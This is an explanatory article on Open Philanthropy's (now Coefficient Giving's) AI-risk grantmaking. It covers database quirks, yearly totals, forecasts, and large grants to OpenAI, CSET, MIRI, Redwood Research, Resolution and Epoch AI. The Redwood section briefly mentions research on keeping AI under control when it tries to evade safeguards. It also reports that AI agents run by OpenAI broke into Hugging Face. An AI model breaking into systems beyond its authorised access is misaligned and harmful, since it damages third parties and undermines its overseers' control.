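# Open Philanthropy's annual grantmaking on AI risk

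## What Open Philanthropy is and how its AI grants are recorded

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in the United States that has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk, which is one of about a dozen causes it supports, including global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. The organisation publishes most of its grants in a public database that gives the recipient, amount, date and category of each. Outside estimates of its AI spending usually start from this database, so they depend on how and when the organisation records each grant.

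### Who gives the money and who decides

According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders, the organisation grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving* dates the start to September 2011, the year Tuna and Moskovitz set up their foundation. The joint project was first called GiveWell Labs. Coefficient Giving counts its own giving from 2014.

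When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes. Other donors had supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. Ten months later, TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) put the organisation's total at about $7 billion. That is a large increase, since its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected to give away $2 billion in all of 2026. Either the 2025 total was well above $4 billion or the later figure includes money promised for future years. Good Ventures is still the partner that provides the most money. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the two organisations were speeding up their giving.

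When Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it also turned its programmes, one for each cause, into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) described this as a move from working mainly with one partner to advising several major donors. It also draws up custom lists of grants for donors who want to make the final choice themselves. A total for the AI fund therefore now measures the money Coefficient Giving has directed, some of which may come from other donors.

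The staff choose the grants, but another body usually pays. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the company that employs most of the staff submits a recommendation to a sister entity, Coefficient Giving Advisors, or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does the legal checks and makes the formal decision, which is why the entries almost always read that Open Philanthropy "recommended" a grant. Over 99.5% of the grants that the staff conditionally approved have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or delay the grant.

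### What counts as AI risk

The organisation defines the cause by its most severe risks. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list these as extreme misuse (the design of bioweapons, or surveillance that entrenches an authoritarian government), loss of human control over advanced AI agents, and change so rapid that it sets off military crises. They are sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. The money goes to technical research, policy work and capacity building. Technical research includes tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Policy work includes safety standards and think tanks, and capacity building means fellowships, courses and career advice that bring more people into the field. Grants that merely use AI are recorded elsewhere, so one to develop an AI diagnosis of rheumatic heart disease sits under global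 health research. Much of the newer interest in what AI will do for poor countries also falls outside the cause. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), for example, describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10–30 million on AI and global health, which is separate from the AI fund. A total of all grants with AI in their titles would therefore include work that is not about AI risk.

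### From investigation to database entry

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate the procedure. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records the first grant, $5,555,550 over five years, awarded in August 2016 to launch the centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that an academic centre could help establish AI safety research as a field. In January 2021 it awarded the centre a larger grant, also over five years.

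Under the procedure Coefficient Giving now describes, a staff member called the grant investigator starts such a renewal by writing a short summary and asking senior colleagues whether the idea is worth pursuing. Staff often skip this step for renewals, but usually only when the new grant is not much larger than the old one, and the 2021 grant was more than twice the size of the previous one. The investigator then gathers the case for the work and a budget, which typically takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year commitments, and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator's manager and the senior leadership then receive a fuller write-up and generally decide within a week or two. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without these steps.

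In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. At the median wait, a grant to a university abroad that is approved in late October is paid the following January. The investigator commonly asks the recipient for updates every six months while the grant runs, and a new investigation begins when the grant nears its end.

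Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the older routine, in which communications staff drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes checked it for accuracy. The 2021 page for the Berkeley centre fits this pattern. Open Philanthropy says that Nick Beckstead, the investigator, reviewed the page but did not write it, and that Berkeley staff also reviewed it. The page lists the grant as $11,955,246 over five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes the same grant in nearly the same words, so anyone who merged the two organisations' grant lists without removing duplicates would count it twice.

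### Multi-year grants

A grants database records commitments, entering the full amount promised under one date when a grant is approved. A payment is money that reaches the recipient in a given year. The yearly figures for commitments and payments are nearly the same for a one-year grant, but they differ greatly for the Berkeley centre, as the two grants show when listed both as commitments and as payments spread evenly. The even spread assumes equal yearly payments starting in the year of the award.

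| Year | Commitment | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.56m | $1.11m |
| 2017–2020, each year | $0 | $1.11m |
| 2021 | $11.96m | $2.39m |
| 2022–2025, each year | $0 | $2.39m |

Support for the centre jumps in 2021 and then drops to zero for four years if grants are counted as commitments, but it roughly doubles in 2021 and stays there if they are spread evenly over their terms. Spreading them moves about $9.6 million out of 2021, and several grants of this size approved in the same year can produce a peak in commitments that no recipient would have noticed. Recent grants can have the same effect. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that copies grant records into its own pages, has a September 2025 entry for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, of $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year.

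The commitments column is better for showing what the funder decided in a year. The even spread is better for estimating what the centre had available each year, but it assumes equal payments, because the entry gives only the grant's total and term, not a payment schedule.

The amounts can also change after a grant is recorded. The 2021 entry for the Berkeley centre has a note that the amount was updated in April 2024. Summaries from before and after that date give about $11 million, or $2.2 million a year, which is probably the earlier figure. If the update was a top-up, money that Open Philanthropy decided on years later is now recorded under January 2021. A smaller grant changed much more in proportion. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* lists $500,000 over two years for interns at the same centre. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative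 — CHAI Internships* lists what appears to be the same entry at $1,050,000, with a note that it was updated in May 2025. Two people who add up the same past year from copies of the database made at different times can therefore get different totals without either making a mistake.

### Late entries and unpublished grants

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* sets out the current rules. Each fund now has its own database, which covers the "vast majority" of the grants in the fund's history. Entries typically appear within a few months of the grant, or later if the grantee wants to announce it first, and some entries combine several similar grants. Until 2025, Open Philanthropy also named a backlog of unwritten pages as a cause of delay. A count made in January will therefore miss many of the previous autumn's grants, and the total for the latest year tends to be too low.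 An apparent fall in the final year of a chart is unreliable until someone repeats the count some months later.

Some grants are never published. Open Philanthropy said it withheld grants to protect grantees in countries that persecute people who run charitable projects, to avoid helping the opponents of groups that work on contentious political issues, and to honor requests for privacy. Coefficient Giving now describes such cases as rare. But "almost all" and "vast majority" refer to the number of grants, and a few large omissions could affect the total more than dozens of small ones. The database probably understates policy work more than technical work, because a group lobbying on AI regulation may have good reason to hide a grant, while a university laboratory has little reason to hide one for interpretability research. Outsiders cannot tell how large this difference is. The *AI safety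 funder bulletin*, which counted the 2025 grants from the public lists, treats the total of unpublished AI grants as unknown.

A public entry can also lack an amount, in which case a program that adds up the column will treat it as zero. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI listing showed no amount for a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory.

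It is less clear how contracts and investments are recorded. Coefficient Giving may publish contracts that resemble grants, such as those that pay for publicly available research, but it does not commit to publishing the rest. The old database covered grants and impact investments, while the current rules mention only grants and contracts. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive a share of the funder's AI investments. Invested money may come back with a profit, so it makes little sense to add it to a grant total without saying so.

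### AI work outside the AI category

Every entry in the old database had a focus area. For AI risk this was Potential Risks from Advanced AI, which became the fund Navigating Transformative AI. But Open Philanthropy recorded much of its funding for AI safety training under another category, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. It advertised calls for proposals to increase the number of people working on AI risk on its AI programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Yet in the full listing of November 2025, it listed $1,647,005 for the London Initiative for Safe AI and $77,000 for research scholarships at AI Safety Argentina under capacity building, so anyone who filtered the database by the AI category would have missed both.

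This is harder to correct for because the line between the categories does not follow the type of work. AI safety bootcamps run by ML4Good ($140,382) were in the AI category, though they train newcomers much as the Argentine scholarships do. An $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin titled "AI Safety Research" was labeled Global Catastrophic Risks. There are also errors, or at least debatable cases, in the other direction. Global Shield received $2,320,000 for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics, and all of it counted as AI.

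Since the change of name, an analyst has to combine at least two databases. The second covers the fund described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which reports more than 250 grants totalling over $400 million. The AI programme itself reported $450 million or more in May 2025, so including this fund can nearly double a cumulative total. The fund concentrates on AI and biological risks, and it also supports effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and sends people into both fields. An AI total is therefore too low if it omits the fund and too high if it includes all of it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* used both funds for its 2025 count. A more accurate figure would require reading each entry and judging how much of the work of, for example, a student group or a career adviser was about AI.

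## Yearly and cumulative totals

Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Figures for earlier years come from outsiders who added up the grants in its database. Their totals for 2019 and 2023 are each under $50 million, so the recent growth is steep even allowing for differences in what the figures cover.

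| Year | Sum of public grants | Organisation's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | – | – |
| 2019 | about $40m | – |
| 2020–2022 | – | – |
| 2023 | about $46m | – |
| 2024 | – | $168m |
| 2025 | $409.3m | $351m |
| 2026 | $286.9m (to mid-October) | over $1bn (expected) |

The 2019 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. It used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate what the whole effective altruism movement spent on AI safety, so the figure may include some money from other funders. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, cites that estimate and gives the figure for 2023. For 2025 and 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* added up the public grants of two funds. Of the 2025 total, $324.3 million came from the AI fund and $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which pays for much of the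 capacity building.

### Running totals

In May 2024 Open Philanthropy reported that its AI programme had given over $370 million across more than 240 grants. By May 2025 the reported total had risen to over $450 million across more than 320 grants. Both totals exclude most capacity building.

By October 2026, the AI fund's public grants for 2025 and 2026 came to about $565 million. Adding them to the May 2024 total gives $935 million, which omits the grants made in the rest of 2024. Adding them to the May 2025 total gives just over $1 billion, which counts the grants of early 2025 twice. The actual total of public AI grants is probably between the two, and more than half of it dates from 2025 and 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the public list also lacks three 2026 grants worth over $240 million in total. With those included, the AI programme had committed about $1.2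 billion since 2015.

### What the database counts found

Grilo (2022) made the first detailed count in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*. He took the 107 grants listed on the website under Potential Risks from Advanced AI and converted the amounts to 2020 dollars. He used the website's labels because only three grants in the downloadable file carried the AI label. A straight line fitted to the seven yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 rose by $9.3 million a year, but it explained only 42% of the variation between years. If there were no trend, a slope at least that far from zero would occur about 11% of the time.

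Grilo's slope and forecasts imply that Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $31 million a year from 2015 to 2021, or roughly $215 million in total. This average is the line's value at the middle year, 2018, as it is for any line fitted in this way. The slope and forecasts also imply that a typical year fell about $26 million above or below the line, nearly as much as the average itself.

McAleese attributed the jumps in yearly totals to large multi-year grants. He found that the median AI grant was about $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million. Grilo tested the distribution of grant sizes and found it consistent with a lognormal curve, in which most values are small and a few are very large.

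McAleese's cumulative total was $336 million, less than the $370 million Open Philanthropy had reported eight months before his update. Dividing his total by his mean grant size gives roughly 200 grants, about 40 fewer than Open Philanthropy had reported. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI. He also dated the organisation's founding to 2017, so he may have left out the first two years of grants, and he may have kept an older total when he updated the rest.

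In October 2024 Barnes reported a third count, in which grants for technical work other than evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) had apparently fallen by over 80% since 2022. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy replied that the entries for 2024 were incomplete.

Nadeau was right about the entries, but Barnes had noticed a real problem. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger put the year's technical commitments at roughly $50 million. About half went to benchmarks for AI agents, leaving about $25 million for all other technical research. Berger wrote that spending had been too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and he thought the organisation took too long to notice that better AI models were making safety experiments more useful.

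### The organisation's own figures

The figures in the table's right-hand column come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026 by Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president. She described their scope as "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". She also reported $352 million in commitments for August 2026, slightly more than for the whole of 2025.

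Technical research accounted for most of the first increase. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If Oehlsen counted technical work the same way, it accounts for $111 million of the $183 million increase. Berger attributed the growth in technical grants to a request for proposals, for which the team had also simplified its approval process. Open Philanthropy had originally planned to spend at least $40 million through the request.

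The second jump surprised the people in charge. In the same letter, dated March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff had limited time and some teams planned to spend it starting new organisations that would not absorb large sums until 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Oehlsen expected the total to nearly triple.

Her main reason was that she had come to think AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years. She cited progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and her own daily use of the technology. She also expected a wave of new donors. Because organisations take time to hire and plan, she argued that money now is worth more to them than money in two years, and that a larger field would be able to use the new donors' money well.

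Coefficient Giving was able to spend more partly because of a project in spring 2026 to speed up grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Grants also became larger. Oehlsen wrote that most of the grants over $20 million that the organisation had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026. In the public list, the average AI fund entry rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, even without the three missing grants. With Good Ventures also speeding up its giving, Oehlsen named staff time as the main limit on the work.

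Her figures are commitments, and some of the largest 2026 grants run for two or three years, so recipients' budgets will have grown by less. She treated the dollar figures as only a proxy for progress.

### Why the two sets of figures disagree

The public record of the AI programme shows far less for 2024 than Oehlsen's $168 million. The closest figure to a yearly sum is the rise in the programme's running total between May 2024 and May 2025, which was only about $80 million. For 2025, however, the bulletin's count exceeds her figure by $58 million.

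Differences in scope explain the direction of both gaps. Oehlsen included fieldbuilding, much of which falls outside the AI category, so her 2024 figure should be higher than a count of that category. The bulletin's 2025 count includes the whole Opportunities fund, some of which does not concern AI. Counting only the AI fund would put the public sum for 2025 at $324.3 million, which is again below her figure.

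It is harder to tell whether her figures include policy grants. Her description does not mention policy, but Berger and Oehlsen had counted policy work as part of "AI safety and security" in 2025.

The $168 million total for 2024 probably includes policy grants. Subtracting the $46 million for technical research leaves $122 million. Without policy grants, all of that would have gone to security and fieldbuilding. Security was probably a small part, since Open Philanthropy admitted that its information security work had lacked a clear owner in recent years. Fieldbuilding would then have received around $100 million or more. But the entire Opportunities fund lists only $85.0 million for 2025, a year in which total AI giving doubled. Some fieldbuilding grants are in the AI category, but they would have to be very large to make up the difference.

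The 2025 figures fit this reading less well. If Oehlsen counted policy, her $351 million should include nearly everything in the AI fund. That would leave only about $27 million for AI work in the Opportunities fund, less than a third of that fund's total, although much of what it supports concerns AI.

Differences in how grants are dated could resolve the conflict. If staff committed $30 million late in 2024 and the database lists those grants under 2025, her 2025 total could include about two-thirds of the Opportunities fund. Such shifts do seem to happen. The *AI safety funder bulletin* recorded a drop in the fund's 2025 total from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September 2026, and suggested that grants had been given new dates or categories. Her figures probably include most policy grants paid for by Good Ventures, but she did not say so.

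Money from other donors also complicates the comparison. Open Philanthropy generally left it out of the database to avoid taking credit for other people's giving, and warned that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of its work. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. The omission probably matters most in policy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of conservative policy groups that might do useful work but may not suit Good Ventures, and says that European groups benefit from visibly European funders. By then the organisation was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and it is unclear whether Oehlsen's totals include any of their money.

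The public list is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 technical grants in 2025, but the AI fund lists only 189 grants of every kind for that year. Combined entries may explain some of the shortfall. The list becomes more complete over time. The August 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* found 226 grants worth about $400 million for 2025, and by mid-October the count had reached 232 grants and $409.3 million. For 2026, the list is still a poor measure of the total, because Oehlsen's figure for August alone exceeds everything the two funds had published for the year by mid-October.

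For 2024 and later, her figures are the better guide to how much the organisation decided to spend on AI, but the database is better for finding out who received the money.

### AI's share of all giving

AI has grown from a modest part of the organisation's work to perhaps half of it. McAleese put AI safety at about 12% of all the money Open Philanthropy had given. According to Coefficient Giving, the organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, which implies a 2024 total of around $670 million. Based on these totals and Oehlsen's figures, AI's share was about a quarter in 2024 and about a third in 2025.

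Her $1 billion would be half of the $2 billion that Berger expected to give away in 2026, but the final share could be lower. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quoted Berger as saying in late August that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as "last year". If he meant the whole of 2025, it had spent more than $2 billion by then.

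### Forecasts for 2025

Grilo extended his trend line to 2025 and, after adding inflation, predicted $105 million. The median forecast in Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021), which combines predictions from the site's users, was $75.5 million when forecasting closed in May 2025. Half of the predicted probability lay between $45.7 million and $119 million.

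Metaculus scheduled Charles's (2021) question to resolve on 1 January 2026, and it was still unresolved in November 2025. The result should be far above the median on any reasonable reading of the question, since the AI fund's public grants alone came to more than four times the median and three times Grilo's prediction.

Grilo's line was a weak basis for a forecast. With only seven scattered points, a standard 95% range for 2025 would have run from below zero to about $230 million, but the forecast was given as a single figure of $105 million. The actual 2025 total was well above even the top of that range, so the unevenness of the early totals cannot be the whole explanation. The line was also too high for 2023, at about $82 million compared with McAleese's count of $46 million. Totals from before 2022 could not reflect the change in strategy in 2025, when the organisation decided that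 it had been spending too slowly and rebuilt its technical team.

The Metaculus forecasters had later information, but their median forecast changed little. It was $70.4 million in July 2022, according to Grilo, and $64.9 million on Metaculus in March 2025. That month, Berger wrote that the organisation was "playing catchup" on technical safety. Only 23 people took part in the forecast, and some had probably not updated their predictions.

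Forecasters did much better on the organisation's overall giving. The median forecast in Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant in 2025?* (2021) was $606 million, and the actual total was over $1 billion. The median forecasts for AI giving and total giving implied that AI would receive about 12% of the total, almost exactly its historical share. The total was about 1.7 times as large as expected and AI's share was nearly three times as large, so the larger mistake was to assume that AI would remain a minor cause.

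The same assumption seems to underlie the forecasts for 2030. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for AI grants in 2030 was $142 million, and Grilo's line gave $170 million. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed more than twice either amount.

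## The largest grants and what they paid for

A few of Open Philanthropy's AI grants were more than a hundred times the size of its median grant. Seven of the largest went to five organisations.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30.0m | 3 years | $10.0m |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | $55.0m | 5 years | $11.0m |
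| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | August 2021 | $38.9m | 3 years | $13.0m |
| Redwood Research | November 2025 | $36.6m | – | – |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70m | 2 years | over $35m |
| Resolution | 2026 | $160m ($52m conditional) | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68m | 3 years | $22.7m |

### OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed what it called a partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. He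 planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the work the money paid for. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside academia and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important if such AI arrived within 20 years, and that a funder already working with OpenAI could respond to events that nobody could plan for in 2017.

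Open Philanthropy was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other sources of money. Even so, a yearly payment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, a quarter of its functional expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million.

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits largely on its technical advisers' opinions. It also spoke to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but did not publish what they said.

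OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies, and critics argue that Open Philanthropy helped it get there. They object that the money was unrestricted and that $30 million was a lot to pay for one board seat. In 2026 a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public reflection on what had gone wrong. Karnofsky has defended it on the original grounds that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance for a few crucial early years.

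The critics' case depends on how much slower OpenAI would have grown without the grant. The money mattered in 2017, but it was tiny compared with what OpenAI later raised from investors, and other donors might have replaced it. Karnofsky's defence depends on what he changed while he was on the board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would review informally each year, and in more depth before any renewal, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. The grant page contains no such review. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but that counts in the grant's favour only if Open Philanthropy influenced the company. Without an account of what Karnofsky achieved, outsiders have little evidence of a benefit to weigh against having funded a company that is now racing to build the technology.

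### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials were too focused on staying ahead in technology, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can start an arms race. It hoped well-informed advisers would make officials more alert to such risks.

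Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could fail. The risks might still be too speculative for CSET to give useful advice, and CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. Matheny was a large part of the case for the grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy evidently decided that CSET could manage without him, because it gave the centre another $38,920,000 over three years that August.

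Open Philanthropy also made a top-up grant of $8 million in January 2021, which it recorded separately. The three grants come to $101.9 million. An article on CSET's website gives $42 million for the last of them, about $3 million more than the grant page, and puts the centre's total funding at over $100 million. Its figure for the last grant may include money from elsewhere or a later addition.

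Grants of this size dominate the early yearly totals. CSET's $55 million grant exceeds 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $40 million for 2019, so that estimate cannot be the full total of that year's commitments. 80,000 Hours may have spread large grants over their terms, in which case CSET would have added only $11 million, or left out some policy work. In 2021, CSET's two grants and the renewal for the Berkeley centre came to almost $59 million, nearly twice the average yearly total that Grilo's figures imply for 2015 to 2021. CSET alone received close to half of all the money in those seven years.

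Coefficient Giving credits CSET with producing detailed public data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance that policymakers, researchers and journalists use. But Open Philanthropy funded CSET to improve government decisions, and consulting the data may or may not change what officials decide.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy gave far less to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it published its doubts about the nonprofit in unusual detail. MIRI has worked on AI risk since long before most researchers took the subject seriously. Its main programme in 2016, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. One research problem was how a system should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computing power to verify.

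To judge this work, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though no outsider reviewed the fifth, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' impression by comparing the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

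MIRI had predicted that reviewers, lacking time for enough discussion, would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy also took its own uncertainty seriously. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, and thought any amount from zero up to that was defensible. It chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to how much good the funder expects the research to do. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest it had ever received and said it would help to double the research team again.

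The next grant came sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a result that outside academics had not seen in 2016. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made enough other AI grants that a larger one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

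In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted another $2,652,500 over two years. Its view of the pros and cons had changed little, and it let a committee set the amount. In 2020 it granted $7,703,750, bringing its general support to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but the largest grant came four years later. That grant appears to have been the last for general support, and Open Philanthropy does not explain why on the pages for the earlier grants.

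Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and MIRI in the same year, although MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and OpenAI was building the systems that might cause them. Berger and Oehlsen said Open Philanthropy deliberately funded grantees who disagreed in this way. The field was new and nobody knew which approach would work, so it preferred to back several.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control even if they try to get around safeguards. Open Philanthropy helped it get started, and Berger told Smith that Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

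Reports in September 2026 gave different figures for Redwood's funding, almost certainly because they described two separate grants from Coefficient Giving. Smith wrote that Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025, and The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the exact amount in grant records, $36,566,000. Coefficient Giving said that it had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. The press was still quoting the smaller grant after staff had recommended the larger one. If the second grant is all new money, Coefficient Giving promised Redwood more than $106 million in less than a year.

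Redwood's reputation has some support from outside its funder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now does similar research. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, another research nonprofit, to investigate. According to The Next Web, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. OpenAI didn't need to please Coefficient Giving, so its choice is better evidence of Redwood's competence than praise from Berger.

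### The 2025 request for proposals

Most of the grants above began with conversations between Open Philanthropy and a particular organisation. In early 2025 it also tried an open call for technical research. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set out a plan to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas in five groups, from finding inputs that make a model misbehave to theories of how models generalise from their training. Staff starred the areas they most wanted to fund and marked three where they would be hard to persuade, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. They admitted the list was biased towards subjects they knew.

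Applicants first sent a 300-word submission, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those who passed sent a fuller plan and budget. For small grants, the plan, budget and a short video call were usually enough, while large grants needed more discussion. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation. Applications closed on 15 April, but applicants whom staff had asked to revise their first submission had until 15 July.

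Open Philanthropy said at launch that the request was partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding. It is unclear how many people applied or how much they received in total. Berger's figure of $157 million for 2025 covers all technical grants, including Redwood's $36.6 million and possibly FAR.AI's $28.7 million. Both grants are so far above the usual range that they were probably made outside the request. Without them, about $92 million remains for the team's other grants, including ordinary renewals. Grants made through the request may well have exceeded the planned $40 million, but they probably totaled less than $92 million.

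By May 2026 some staff were moving away from open requests for proposals. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving had closed one because nobody suitable had applied to fill important gaps, and it wanted to free up time to start new organisations. Finding a founder takes more staff time per dollar granted than judging an application.

### Resolution and Epoch AI

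Coefficient Giving described its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, as the largest AI safety grant it had ever made. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for mathematical and experimental research on alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Resolution will pay salaries well above the usual nonprofit level and pass on a small part of the base to other researchers. It does not plan to train large models itself.

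Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas complex multi-year grants usually take four to six months to investigate. Resolution argues that the hurry is justified because superintelligence may arrive within a few years and AI systems have only recently become able to help with theory. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and had little track record, so Coefficient Giving was mostly backing Irving and his plan. Making $52 million conditional limits the loss if Resolution cannot find the people it needs. It also means that Resolution could receive up to $52 million less than the headline figure, a gap equal to almost half of the base grant.

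Coefficient Giving moved even faster on an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. This grant, Resolution's $160 million and Redwood's $70 million or more add up to just over $240 million. The three 2026 grants missing from the public list in October have the same combined value, so they may well be these three.

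Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and tests AI systems, with $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $25.1 million from the same funder between June 2022 and July 2026. The new grant provides more than three times as much per year as the earlier support, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

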